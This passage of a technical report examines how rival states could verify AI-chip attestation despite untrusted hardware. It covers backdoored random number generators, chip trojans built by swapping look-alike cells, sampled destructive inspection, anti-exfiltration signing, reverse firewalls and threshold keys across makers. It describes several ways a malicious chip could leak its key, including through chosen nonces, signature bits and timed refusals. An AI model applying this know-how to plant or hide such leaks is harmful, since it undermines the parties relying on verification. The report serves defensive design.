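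| Encrypted counter in place of real noise | No | No | No |
| ROCA's pattern in RSA primes | Yes, from public keys | Yes | Yes |
| Hint to the maker in an RSA public key | No | No | Only a weak SETUP |
| Nonces from a secret shared with the vendor, where the specification requires RFC 6979 | No, unless the laboratory can load its own key | No | Yes, by recomputing them |
| Wrong answer to one secret input | No | Yes, if the answer is checkable | Yes |

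A Verifier that keeps every signed report is already an online watchdog. To become an omniscient watchdog, it would also need the attestation key, which would let it forge the Prover's reports.

Watchdogs compare a chip with its specification, so they can't detect a backdoor in the specification itself. A chip that implemented Dual_EC_DRBG perfectly, with the NSA's constants, would match the published standard. The game also covers only what the tester sees, so it can miss a chip that produces correct outputs but leaks its key through timing or power use.

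An offline watchdog can detect more if the designers separate the noise source from the calculations that follow. Those calculations always give the same output for the same input, so a laboratory with the raw noise can repeat them and compare the results. This would expose Becker and colleagues' trojan almost immediately, because its fixed state bits make the final output differ from the specified output, even though the noise source is untampered.

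### What certification adds

Current standards require laboratories to examine the raw noise as well as the finished numbers. In NIST's series, SP 800-90A covers the algorithms that expand a random seed into a longer sequence, SP 800-90B covers the noise sources, and SP 800-90C, which completed the series in September 2025, covers how to combine the two.

atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, a page from an accredited laboratory, describes how it assesses a noise source. The laboratory tests one million raw samples from a continuous run and another million that it collects by restarting the source. John Kelsey's 2016 presentation on a draft of SP 800-90B set the second part at 1,000 restarts with 1,000 samples from each, as Kelsey explained to a NIST workshop. Restarting can catch a source that always begins with the same values, but not an encrypted counter that remembers where it stopped.

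The laboratory estimates the entropy from these samples. Hall (2021), in a NIST workshop presentation, quotes the standard's warning that its estimates depend on statistical assumptions that may not hold for every source. The applicant therefore also has to explain how the physical process produces the claimed entropy. In a 2023 presentation on lessons from its reviews, NIST said that an applicant can't just count how often each value appears in a sample and calculate the entropy from those counts. If the applicant claims that the noise follows a bell curve, for example, reviewers expect the applicant to state the curve's mean and spread and use them in the calculation.

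The reviewers also ask whether the "raw" noise is really raw. A circuit that only turns a voltage into a 0 or 1 is digitising the noise, but one that also mixes bits together or feeds them back may hide a defect before the tests begin.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has its own rules, AIS 20/31, for evaluating random number generators under the Common Criteria. For a physical generator, the rules require a stochastic model, a mathematical description of how the noise arises and how much entropy it provides. In its guide *Introduction to the SP 800-90 Series*, the vendor SafeLogic expects the next version of SP 800-90B to move closer to the German rules.

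These requirements improve on testing the output, but they work best when the applicant is honest. A malicious chip could pass an encrypted counter through a filter that makes 56% of the bits ones, then output the result as raw noise. If the applicant supplied a plausible but false description of the circuit, the samples would match the model. A chip could also output real noise only while a laboratory was testing it.

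Certification of the generator may not cover what happens to its numbers afterwards, and the ROCA flaw lay in that later stage. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025) allows a generator to have no noise source of its own and get its starting value from another device. That may suit a cheap smartcard, but if the other device belongs to the factory, the factory can keep a copy of the value.

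A rival state might also distrust the standard, NIST's SP 800-90B, because two NSA employees helped with it, according to its acknowledgements. Their help isn't evidence of a flaw, and the requirements are public, but after Dual EC a foreign government would have reason to check them for itself.

### Cells that look alike

Someone who doubts the maker's description can examine the circuit. In the usual procedure, as Hepp and colleagues outline it, a laboratory removes the chip's packaging, strips away its layers one at a time and photographs each with a scanning electron microscope. One layer may need up to 1,000 images. Software stitches these together, stacks the layers and identifies the wires and components. This produces a netlist, a map of which components connect to which. Analysts then have to work out what the circuit does.

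Most digital circuits consist of standard cells, small ready-made blocks from the factory's library. An inverter, for example, turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes its input on unchanged. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily a factory or a hacker could swap one cell for another without an inspector noticing. It uses images of four chips, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres, that Puschner and colleagues made public in 2023.

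Their method compares the positions of vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots when a laboratory photographs the chip from behind. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed most of the imaging noise. They then scored the similarity of each pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. The score is 0.75 if 12 of 16 dots match, and 1 if they all match, in which case the dots can't distinguish the cells however sharp the image is.

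| Chip | Pairs with a score of 1 | Planted swaps found, 2023 and 2026 methods | False alarms, 2023 and 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 | 136; 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 | 6; over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 1 | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 | 11; 16 |
| 28 nm | 5 | 3 of 6; 6 of 6 | 343; 91 |

The new detector found all 24 swaps that Puschner and colleagues had planted, including three that the earlier method missed. It raised fewer false alarms at 90 and 28 nanometres but slightly more at 40. At 65 nanometres, it often misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using the old and new methods together, because they fail for different reasons.

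The perfect score offers limited reassurance, because an attacker who knew which pairs of cells look alike would swap those. When the researchers tested cells from the most similar pairs at 90 and 40 nanometres, neither method could reliably tell them apart. Most of the closest pairs have opposite functions, such as an inverter and a buffer. To show what such a swap could do, the researchers altered the design of a small open-source processor, though they did not manufacture the altered chip. Two swaps in a 28-nanometre version were enough to give every program the highest level of access.

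The identical pair at 40 nanometres is particularly relevant to random number generators. One cell supplies a constant 1 and the other a constant 0, and designers use them for values and settings that should never change. For example, a storage cell may have a reset input that forces it to 0, and a designer who doesn't need the reset can connect that input to the constant that keeps it off. Swapping in the other constant would hold the storage cell at 0 permanently. If that storage cell held part of the generator's key or counter, the attacker would know that bit in advance. One constant can feed several inputs, so a single swap might fix several bits.

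This would have much the same effect as Becker and colleagues' dopant trojan, but the attacker would have less freedom. They could change only constants already in a useful place, and the 40-nanometre chip had only 31 instances of these two cells in total. It would also be hard to choose stuck values that still gave the right self-test checksum.

Designers can prevent hidden swaps by using neither cell in a look-alike pair. The factory's library would still contain both, but any cell an attacker swapped in would look different from the one it replaced. Dorschel and colleagues tried this on their 28-nanometre processor design, banning nine types of cell. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power use rose by 0.022%. They didn't measure these effects at 40 nanometres, where designers would need another way to supply constants.

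This defence assumes that the designer is honest and that the attacker only swaps standard cells. The study does not cover a factory that alters dopants. Special microscope techniques can reveal such changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect these techniques to be costly and difficult to apply across a whole chip. They also expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink. This trend is a problem for AI chips, whose features are much smaller than 28 nanometres, but a separate attestation chip could use an older process and a cell library without identical-looking pairs.

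### How many chips to take apart

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to protect chips from design through manufacturing and finds that no single technique is sufficient. It recommends several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for the chips that would do the most harm if compromised, and suggests that neutral third parties carry out the checks. An attestation chip would be an obvious candidate for the strictest checks.

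Taking a chip apart destroys it, so Baker and colleagues propose taking apart only a random sample. If a fraction p of the chips contain a payload, a random sample of n chips will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The costs below use Baker and colleagues' figure of $30,000 per H100 and exclude laboratory work.

| Share of chips with the payload | Chance that a sample of 100 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Value of the chips in that larger sample |
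|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 | $1.8 million |
| 1% | 63% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 | $90 million |

Sampling works well against a payload that has to be in many chips. If a Prover needed altered circuits in 4,000 of its 10,000 chips to hide a training run, a sample of ten would have a 99.4% chance of including an altered chip. But a vendor state that wanted to read data might get something useful from only ten rigged chips among the 10,000, and a sample of 100 would probably miss them all.

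These figures assume that the laboratory always recognises a rigged chip. If it had an independent 50% chance of recognising each one, a sample of 100 would catch a 1% contamination only 39% of the time. With a look-alike cell, the chance may be close to zero for every chip, so a larger sample wouldn't help. Sample size also matters little if the factory's masks put the same payload in every chip, because one chip then contains all the evidence and the result depends on how well the laboratory can read it.

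Faster inspection can also reduce coverage. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping many copies at once, each to a different layer. This works if all the copies are the same. But if only 1% are rigged and the change is confined to one layer, inspecting 100 chips this way checks that layer on only one chip. The chance of finding the change is then 1%, compared with 63% if that layer were checked on all 100. Scanning only the security block is a safer way to save time, provided inspectors also check that the rest of the chip can't bypass it.

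Inspectors could also screen every chip cheaply first. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes measuring each chip's power use and sending the unusual ones for detailed examination. This could help find a payload that is in only a few chips, if it changes their power use enough to measure. It wouldn't help if every chip had the same payload, because none would stand out.

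Rivals would also have to agree on who chooses the sample and whom to believe afterwards. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop that Flashbots published, suggests registering every chip in a batch and then using public randomness to select some for testing. The workshop did not settle on a complete protocol. One difficulty is that a laboratory may destroy the evidence for its own finding. A half-dismantled chip can no longer sign anything to prove which chip it was, so the maker could deny that it was genuine. A dishonest laboratory could also invent a finding. The participants considered examining the chips in public, like an election recount, and secretly adding some altered chips to test the laboratories.

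Inspectors can also watch the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses security processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, suggests locking manufacturing equipment so that it can produce only the approved design, with any change requiring authorisation from an international body. An attacker trying to evade both the lock and random testing might have to compromise several machines unnoticed, direct the rigged chips to a compromised test site, and hope that the final sample or the imaging missed them. That would be much harder than altering one file, but these safeguards would not protect against a backdoor in the approved design.

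### Faithful copies of a malicious design

If the vendor state controls the designer, the payload may be in the official design, and images of the finished chip will then match that design. Baker and colleagues therefore say that a Verifier who distrusts the designer must check that the design has no backdoor, as well as checking that the chip matches it. They list comparing a scanned chip with its source design as an open research problem.

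Access to the design would reveal some payloads that are invisible in the outputs. A reviewer might find an unexplained public key in the circuit that generates RSA primes, or see that the nonce depends on a secret that the specification doesn't mention. Even a strong SETUP hides only which keys are rigged, so its mechanism would still be visible in the design. Firmware needs the same scrutiny, but malicious firmware might misreport its own contents. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to take apart and scan the memory that holds it.

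Review can miss flaws, as it did when experienced researchers failed to find the bug in Juniper's code even though they suspected one. A stronger method is formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a design meets its specification. Baker and colleagues warn that this is laborious and hard to apply to complex hardware, though they say progress in AI might make it cheaper. It is much more realistic for a small signing circuit than for a whole AI chip. The specification also has to be strict. A proof that the chip produces valid ECDSA signatures would not rule out a hidden channel, because signatures that leak the key are valid too.

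Inspectors can check a chip's hardware by taking it apart, but they can't tell whether its key was copied, because copying leaves no trace in the chip. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* points out that a user needs to know both that the hardware is sound and that a signature comes from a key belonging to that hardware.

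## Can a protocol stop a chip from leaking its key?

Yes, a protocol can do this for elliptic curve signatures if a second device, the partner, helps the chip make its keys and signatures and checks every message before it leaves. The partner never learns the chip's private key. At least two bitcoin wallets already use part of this method. The method doesn't prevent leaks through power use or radio, and there seems to be no practical version yet for ML-DSA.

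### Signatures that leave nothing to choose

Some signature schemes, including simple versions of RSA, leave no room for hidden data because each message has exactly one valid signature under a given key. In a toy version of RSA with modulus 55 and exponent 3, a valid signature on the digest 9 is a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 55. The only such number from 0 to 54 is 4, whose cube is 64. A malicious chip therefore has to send 4 to pass the check, just as an honest chip would.

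*Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) proved that these "unique" signatures resist any malicious chip whose signatures always pass the check, even if an attacker keeps changing the chip's program.

They also showed that a chip can leak its key through one random bit per signature. In the Katz–Wang scheme, the signer picks this bit, and anyone with the public key can tell which bit it picked. A malicious chip and its vendor can share a secret list of random bits. For each signature, the chip takes the next bit of its key, flips it if the next bit on the list is a 1, and uses the result in place of the random bit. The vendor undoes the flips and has a 256-bit key after 256 signatures. To everyone else the bits are perfectly random, so even someone with the chip's private key could not detect the leak.

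Some signature schemes that look suitable allow more than one valid signature per message. PSS, a common way of using RSA, adds a random value to each signature, and a chip could choose that value to leak its key. Deriving ECDSA nonces by a fixed rule doesn't solve the problem either, because only someone with the private key can check that the chip followed the rule.

Unique signatures don't help if the vendor already has the key, for example from a hint in the RSA public key. The chip could also sign normally until it receives one secret message, then reply with its private key instead of a signature. Ateniese and colleagues point out that no signature scheme can prevent this by itself. A vendor state that is also the Verifier chooses the challenges, so it could send the secret message in one of them. A partner that checks each signature before passing it on would block the reply, because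 a private key is not a valid signature.

### Nonces that two devices make together

ECDSA allows a huge number of valid signatures for each message, so the partner has to control the nonce. Bitcoin Optech (2024), a technical newsletter, traces the earliest known description of the method to a 2014 post by Gregory Maxwell, and reports that the BitBox02 and Jade wallets use it. For these wallets, the partner is the owner's computer or phone. BitBox's *Anti-klepto explained* says the aim is to limit the wallet's freedom to choose its nonce.

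libwally's *Anti-Exfil Protocol*, a guide for wallet programmers, sets out the steps:

1. The partner picks a random number, t, and sends the chip a hash of it. This commits the partner to t without revealing it.
2. The chip picks a secret number, k₀, and sends the point R₀ = k₀G. This commits the chip to k₀.
3. The partner reveals t, and the chip checks it against the hash.
4. The chip signs with the nonce k = k₀ + H(R₀, t), where H is a hash function.
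5. The partner computes R₀ + H(R₀, t)·G and checks that the signature used that point.

The last check works because adding two nonces and multiplying the total by G gives the same point as multiplying each by G and adding the results. The partner can therefore check the nonce without knowing it.

For an example, take the toy curve again, with a private key of 7 and a message whose digest is 4.

- The chip picks k₀ = 3 and sends R₀ = (10, 6).
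- The partner reveals t = 5. As a stand-in for the hash, both devices add the coordinates of R₀ to t, which gives 21, or 2 modulo 19.
- The chip signs with k = 3 + 2 = 5 and gets r = 9 and s = 2.
- The partner adds 2G to R₀ and gets (9, 16). Its x-coordinate is 9, which matches r.

Suppose the vendor wanted the chip to use 11 as its nonce. The chip would have to choose k₀ so that the total came to 11, but the total depends on t, which the chip hasn't received yet. On a full-sized curve, its chance of choosing the right k₀ is about one in 2^256. If the chip waits for t and then uses 11 anyway, the signature gives the point (13, 10) and the partner rejects the signature.

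The chip can still choose between two valid signatures, because the nonces k and −k give the same r. In the example, these are (9, 2) and (9, 17). The choice can leak one bit per signature, so 256 signatures are enough to leak a 256-bit key. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) prevents this by having the partner pick one of the two at random. Always sending the smaller s would also work.

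The order of the steps also protects the chip from a dishonest partner. If the partner could change t after seeing R₀, it could get two signatures whose nonces shared k₀ and differed by a known amount, then solve for the private key. The chip therefore uses the partner's commitment when it computes k₀, so a different t gives an unrelated k₀.

### What each device must keep secret

A malicious chip could compute k₀ from a secret that it shares with the vendor. The vendor would still need t to find the nonce, so Blockstream's *Anti-Exfil* explains that the partner has to throw t away after using it. The partner also needs a good random number generator, because if t could take only 4.3 billion values, a vendor that knew k₀ could try them all.

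The partner knows t, so only k₀ protects the signing key from it. If the vendor has given the chip a generator with 32 free bits, anyone who controls the partner and has learned the stuck bits can compute every possible k₀, find the one that matches R₀, and solve for the private key. A vendor state that planted a weak generator to read a Prover's data might therefore enable the Prover to forge reports.

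*Non interactive anti-exfil (airgap compatible)* (2024) proposes a shorter version for wallets that never connect to a computer. The computer sends its random number along with the message, and the wallet replies once. But the wallet then knows the random number before it picks k₀, so it can still try different nonces until a few bits of the signature carry leaked data. According to the proposal, this version only narrows the channel. One participant in the discussion warned that the device could use the remaining bits to send pieces of a very long checksum, from which an attacker could rebuild the secret after seeing enough signatures. An attestation chip doesn't need this shortcut, because it can exchange several messages with a nearby partner in a fraction of a second.

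### Keys that two devices make together

Joint nonces don't help if the vendor knew the signing key from the start. True2F, by Dauterman and colleagues, uses a similar exchange to generate the key itself. It is designed for USB tokens that people use to log in to websites, and the browser is the token's partner in the exchange.

The browser commits to a random number, v. The token picks its own number, w, and sends wG. The browser then reveals v, and the token uses v + w as its private key. The browser adds vG to wG to get the public key. On the toy curve, if the browser picks 5 and the token picks 2, the private key is 7. The token sends (6, 3), and the browser adds 5G to get the public key, (0, 6).

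The token had to fix w before it received v, so it can't choose w to make the public key contain a hint for the maker. A maker that knows w still needs v to compute the private key, and someone who breaks into the browser still needs w, so an attacker has to compromise both devices.

The chip and its partner could do this when inspectors install the chip, long after it has left the factory. The maker's certificate would not cover the new key, so the inspectors would have to add the public key to the registry themselves.

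A True2F token derives a separate key for each website from its master key. It sends the browser each new public key with a proof that the token could not have derived any other key for that site. An H100 derives its attestation key partly from firmware measurements, and a future chip could give its partner a similar proof after each firmware update.

The browser also computes exactly what the token should sign, including a count of past logins, so the token can't hide bits in the message. A workload report is harder to predict. The partner can predict the challenge and the certificate number, but a chip might hide a few bits in the last digits of its running time unless the report rounds them off.

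To test True2F, Dauterman and colleagues took a token that Google employees used and changed only its firmware. The token's processor runs at 24 megahertz, roughly a hundredth of a laptop processor's speed.

| Task | Ordinary token | True2F |
|---|---|---|
| Log in, time for the protocol | 23 ms | 57 ms |
| Log in, total time including the browser | 147 ms | 171 ms |
| Register with a website, time for the protocol | 64 ms | 109 ms |

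These delays would hardly matter to a chip that signs a few reports a day. The result is an ordinary ECDSA signature, so websites don't have to change their software, and a Verifier wouldn't have to either.

The researchers rejected a simpler design in which the browser has a copy of the token's secret seed and predicts every message. It would catch any deviation, but anyone who broke into the browser could steal all the keys.

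### Firewalls that hold no secrets

True2F's browser is an example of a reverse firewall, which Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015) introduced. A reverse firewall stops a compromised computer from leaking secrets by changing its messages to remove hidden content while keeping the protocol working. The firewall shares no secrets with the parties to the protocol, and they trust it no more than they trust the connection itself (IACR, 2025). Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz proved that any protocol can be converted into one that works with such a firewall.

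Some signature schemes let anyone replace a valid signature with one chosen at random from all the valid signatures on the same message. Ateniese and colleagues designed a firewall for these schemes that checks each signature, replaces it and sends it on without the signer's help. ECDSA doesn't allow this, so True2F needs the token to take part.

*Subversion-resilient enhanced privacy ID* (Faonio, Fiore and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to attestation. It builds on EPID, a scheme that lets hardware such as Intel SGX sign reports without revealing which chip signed. In this design, the device that cleans the signatures has no secrets, so an intruder who reads its memory finds only public information.

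A reverse firewall can also protect session keys from a weak generator. In the earlier Diffie–Hellman example, an eavesdropper knew that the chip's secret number could only be 3, 8 or 15. The chip picked 3 and sent 10, and the host processor picked 9 and sent 11. Now put a firewall between the chip and the eavesdropper, and let it pick its own random number, 7:

- The firewall raises the chip's 10 to the power 7, modulo 23, and sends the host 14.
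- It raises the host's 11 to the power 7 and sends the chip 7.
- The chip computes 7³ and the host computes 14⁹. Modulo 23, both get 21.

The eavesdropper sees 14, which doesn't match any of the chip's three possible values. Computing 11³ gives 20, which is no longer the shared number.

In practice the chip signs its public value, so the host would reject a value the firewall had changed. The protocol's designers have to allow for the firewall, for example by having the chip sign the changed value. Duverger, Fouque and colleagues (2026) note in *Subversion-resilient Key-exchange in the Post-quantum World* that firewalls for practical secure connections are hard to design, and they study the problem for key exchanges meant to resist quantum computers.

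### Splitting a generator into parts

*Cliptography* (Tang and Yung, 2017) describes defences that keep the underlying algorithms but redesign the specification so that a malicious implementer has fewer ways to cheat. For key generation, the designers can divide the work between a noise source, a hash function and a final step that turns the hashed number into a key. A laboratory then tests each part separately.

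The laboratory can repeat the final step and compare the results. If the chip had put a hint for the maker in an RSA key, the key's second prime would differ from the one the specification gives.

The final step might produce rigged output only on rare inputs that a test is unlikely to include, and a rigged noise source could try to supply those inputs. The hash function makes this difficult. If one input in 2^80 triggers the rigged output, the noise source would have to try about 2^80 numbers to find one whose hash is a trigger. The vendor could prepare a few such numbers in advance for the noise source, but its output would then repeat, and the laboratory could notice.

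The method is much weaker against a noise source that the vendor can predict, such as an encrypted counter, because the vendor can then predict the hashed output too. The laboratory also needs to know that the finished chip contains the parts it tested, connected in the right order, but on a single chip the vendor makes those connections.

Researchers have combined split key generation with unique signatures into a scheme that is secure even if the attacker supplies every algorithm. It still needs a watchdog that sees the signatures in use, because of the secret-message problem. The security proof assumes the hash function is perfectly random, but *Subversion-Resilient Signatures without Random Oracles* (2023) gives constructions that don't need this assumption.

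| Defence | Predictable random numbers | Rigged key generation | Leaks through nonces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique signatures | Signing is safe, but the key may be guessable | No protection | Stops them, because there is no nonce |
| Joint nonces | Protects nonces but not keys | No protection | Stops them |
| Joint key generation | Protects the signing key but not nonces | Stops it | No protection |
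| Firewall for key exchange | Protects session keys | No protection | No protection |
| Split key generator | Helps only if tests can expose the noise source | Stops it if the chip contains the tested parts | No protection |

True2F combines joint keys with joint nonces, so it protects signatures against all three payloads. A chip that also encrypts data would need a firewall for its key exchanges.

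None of these defences prevents leaks through power use or radio, because the partner handles only messages. The partner can better limit leaks through timing by holding each reply and releasing it after a fixed delay. Dauterman and colleagues give five seconds as an example. That would suit a daily report but not a location check based on reply times, since a signal can travel anywhere on Earth and back in well under five seconds.

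### Leaking by refusing to answer

A chip that has no control over the value of its signature can still leak its key by not signing some requests. Ateniese and colleagues describe a malicious signer that outputs a valid signature if the next bit of its key is 1 and a string of zeros if the bit is 0. The firewall blocks the zeros, but the vendor can see that a signature is missing, so it learns one bit per request and has a 256-bit key after 256 requests.

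They proved that no firewall can both prevent this and pass on an honest chip's signatures, unless it shuts down permanently after the first invalid one. A chip can then fail only once, and can reveal only when it failed. Over T requests there are T + 1 possibilities, including no failure, so Dauterman and colleagues put the leak at about log2(T + 1) bits. A chip that reports daily for ten years could leak just under 12 bits, far too few to endanger a 256-bit key.

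With joint nonces, a chip can also refuse to sign in order to influence the nonce. Once the partner has revealed t, the chip can compute the nonce it must use, and it could fake a crash if that nonce doesn't suit the vendor. Retrying with a new t would give it another chance at a nonce that does. libwally's guide therefore says to retry only with the same t and to check that the chip sends the same R₀. Based on what was known in 2020, the guide estimates that an attacker would need more than 100 of these failures, and it advises wallet makers to tell owners to change vendors after about 20. The count carries over to a replacement device if the owner keeps the same key.

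The limit of 12 bits applies to each chip separately, so a large data centre is more exposed. Suppose 10,000 chips store the same 256-bit secret, such as the key that protects a model's weights. If 22 of them each failed on a carefully chosen day during those ten years, the dates could reveal the whole secret. Twenty-two failures among 10,000 chips would probably look like normal wear.

### Is there a version for ML-DSA?

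As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable protocol for a single ML-DSA chip. Dauterman and colleagues left post-quantum signatures for future work. Bitcoin Optech's *Exfiltration-resistant signing* lists draft standards from 2026, but they cover ECDSA and Schnorr signatures, which both use elliptic curves. Such a protocol matters more for ML-DSA than for ECDSA because ML-DSA's hidden channel is much larger. Idrassi's *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding* (2026) lists the channel's capacity for each approved version of the scheme.

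The difficulty comes from the random numbers, y, that hide the private key in z = y + c·s₁. An honest signer picks these numbers evenly from a fixed range, as Schubert, Paskarbeit and colleagues note in *Descent into Broken Trust* (2026).

If the chip and its partner each supplied half of y and added the halves, the totals would not be spread evenly, just as two dice total 7 more often than 12. ECDSA avoids this because its arithmetic wraps around, like the hours on a clock. The chip could wrap the ML-DSA totals too, but the partner wouldn't know which numbers had wrapped, so it couldn't check the result by simple addition. Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues (2026) face a related difficulty in *Pebble*, which describes a way for several devices to sign jointly with ML-DSA.

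The size checks on z cause a second problem, because a malicious chip could discard valid signatures until it found one that suited the vendor. Only someone with the private key could tell that the discarded signatures were valid. The partner can't shut down after the first failed attempt, because honest chips often fail too.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, offer a solution in principle. Dauterman and colleagues note that these proofs can provide a firewall for any signature scheme. A chip and its partner could jointly make a secret seed. The chip would then sign with that seed, using the variant of ML-DSA that adds no fresh randomness, and prove that it had done so. The seed would determine every signing attempt, including the discarded ones, so the chip would have nothing to choose. The proof might be slow on a small chip.

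The closest published alternative divides the key among several devices that sign together. In *TALUS* (2026), one such scheme, four ways of trying to bias the random numbers did not measurably change what the signatures leaked.

For now, a designer may have to choose between resisting quantum computers and closing the channel through which a chip could leak its key. Attestation can keep using ECDSA for longer than encryption can keep using older key exchanges. This is because a Verifier mainly needs to trust a report when it arrives, while a rival can record encrypted data now and decrypt it years later.

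### Who builds the partner?

If one vendor supplied both devices, it could know k₀ and t, and the protocol would protect nobody. Blockstream's *What is Anti-Exfil and how does it work* says its protocol assumes the host computer is uncompromised. Who should build the partner device depends on which side the vendor state is on.

These protocols work best when the vendor state is the Verifier. The Prover should then build and run the partner, because it wants to stop the chip from leaking and so has good reason to choose t at random, delete it and block bad signatures. The Verifier needs to know that the partner can't extract the signing key. That depends on the chip's own random numbers, and the Verifier's industry made the chip.

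If the vendor state is the Prover, the partner has to come from the Verifier but operate inside the Prover's building. A malicious chip could follow the protocol and still leak its key to the Prover through another wire or its power use. So the partner would have to control every connection to the chip, inside an enclosure that the Prover couldn't open unnoticed. This would be very hard for an AI chip, which exchanges huge amounts of data with its memory, host processor and other chips. It is more realistic for a small, separate signing chip with only one data connection.

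If a third state supplies both rivals, neither will want to rely on a partner that the other built. Each rival could contribute its own random number to the nonce, so that the vendor would need both numbers to work out the nonce. A Prover that secretly cooperated with the vendor could still get the key directly from the chip.

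## Can rivals verify without trusting any one chip?

Rivals can split a signing key among chips from several makers, so that no chip holds the whole key and forging a report requires all of them. Researchers have built a prototype. This protects the key, but a validly signed report can still be false. A newer proposal relies less on signed reports. Each side brings its own equipment to record what enters and leaves a data centre, and uses simple optical parts to check the other side's equipment. The proposed equipment was still only a design in June 2026.

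### One key in several chips

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a signing device built from ordinary smart cards. The paper assumes that some of the chips are malicious and nobody can tell which. Malicious chips may produce bad random numbers, leak secrets by radio or stop working, and they may all serve the same attacker, who also controls the wiring between the chips. But the paper also assumes that the attacker can't get into every maker's supply chain. Myst needs an honest operator to choose the makers. It also needs sound software, because one bad program installed on every card would defeat it.

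To make a key, each chip picks a secret number and multiplies the public point G by it. The chips exchange hashes of the resulting points, then reveal the points and check them against the hashes. The sum of the points is the public key. The private key is the sum of the secret numbers, which no chip calculates.

The hashes prevent a malicious chip from choosing its point after seeing the others. Without them, suppose two honest chips reveal 4G and 9G on the toy curve from earlier sections, which add up to 13G. A third chip programmed to make the private key 2 could subtract 13G from 2G and send the result, 8G. It would then have the whole key without having the other two shares.

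Myst makes Schnorr signatures. Unlike ECDSA, the Schnorr formula doesn't divide by the secret nonce, so chips can sign separately and add up the results. Each chip picks a nonce, and the host computer adds the matching points to get R. A hash of R and the message gives a number, e. Each chip then multiplies its key share by e and subtracts the result from its nonce. With e = 4, three chips might produce:

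| Chip | Key share | Nonce | Part of the signature, modulo 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 − 4·4 = 6 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 6 − 4·9 = 8 |
| C | 13 | 12 | 12 − 4·13 = 17 |
| Total, modulo 19 | 7 | 2 | 12 |

The signature is the pair (12, 4). A checker multiplies the public key, 7G, by 4 and adds 12G. The result, 40G, is the same point on this curve as 2G, which is R. Hashing R with the message gives 4 again, so the signature is valid.

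Even if A and B leak all their data to their makers, the makers can't work out the private key, because C's share could be any number from 0 to 18. C's part of the signature doesn't help them, since it also depends on C's nonce. One honest chip is therefore enough to protect the key, provided its random numbers are good. The protocols for a single chip can't stop leaks through power use or radio. Splitting the key limits the damage from these leaks, because a malicious chip can leak only its own share.

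The prototype has 120 smart cards on a custom board, in 40 groups of three, with each card in a group from a different manufacturer. A signature takes about half a second however many cards are in the group, because the cards work at the same time. All 40 groups made 77 signatures a second. One group could sign a daily report for each of 10,000 AI chips in about an hour and a half.

The security proof covers only a small, fixed number of signatures. To save time, Myst also lets the host collect nonce points before it has a message to sign. *TALUS*, a more recent design for joint signatures, warns that revealing such values early makes a known family of attacks possible. A Prover that controlled the host and all but one of the chips would be in a good position to try such an attack. A new system should use a later protocol such as FROST, which ties the nonces to the message.

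### When do several makers count as one?

Mavroudis and colleagues calculate the chance that a group is secure as 1 − pᵏ, where p is the chance that any one chip is bad and k is the number of chips. If p is 10%, the chance that all three chips in a group are bad is 0.1%. But the formula assumes the chips fail independently.

| Group of three chips | Chance that all three are bad |
|---|---|
| Three unconnected makers, each with its own factory | 0.1% |
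| Two makers under one state's control, and a third elsewhere | 1% |
| Three designers who use the same factory | About 10% |

A state that can give orders to two makers needs to succeed only once to get both shares. Baker and colleagues want verification to work even if a government coordinates chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users against the Verifier. Using different brands doesn't protect against that. A shared factory, or foundry, is just as bad, because it could alter all three designs. Separate foundries don't help if they all make the same malicious design. Two makers may also have bought the same random number generator from a third company.

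Mavroudis and colleagues name five smart-card manufacturers with their own foundries: NXP, STMicroelectronics, Samsung, Infineon and Athena. The first four are based in Europe or South Korea, so China might worry that the United States could put pressure on all four. Chips can also expose keys through accidental flaws, as some sold by Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Athena have.

The simplest group for two rivals has one chip from the Prover and one from the Verifier. Neither side can forge a report without the other's chip, and neither has to trust a third country. However, both chips would be in the Prover's building, so the Verifier's chip would have to resist being opened.

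Either side could also stop all reports by having its chip refuse to sign. If any two chips in a group of three could sign, the group could still produce reports when one refused, but two bad chips could forge a report. Mavroudis and colleagues chose to require every chip to sign, because a refusal is easier to notice than a leak. Spare groups with the same key help when chips wear out, but not against a malicious maker with a chip in every group.

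### Joint signatures with ML-DSA

Dividing a key is harder with ML-DSA, because one of the checks on each signing attempt involves the private key, and no chip has the whole key. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, offers one solution. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Masked Lagrange Reconstruction* (Kao, 2026), this scheme tolerates a malicious majority but allows at most six signers. Six should be plenty for an agreement between two or three states. In *Mithril*, a January talk, Niot (2026) said the team planned to submit the scheme to NIST, which has called for proposals of this kind.

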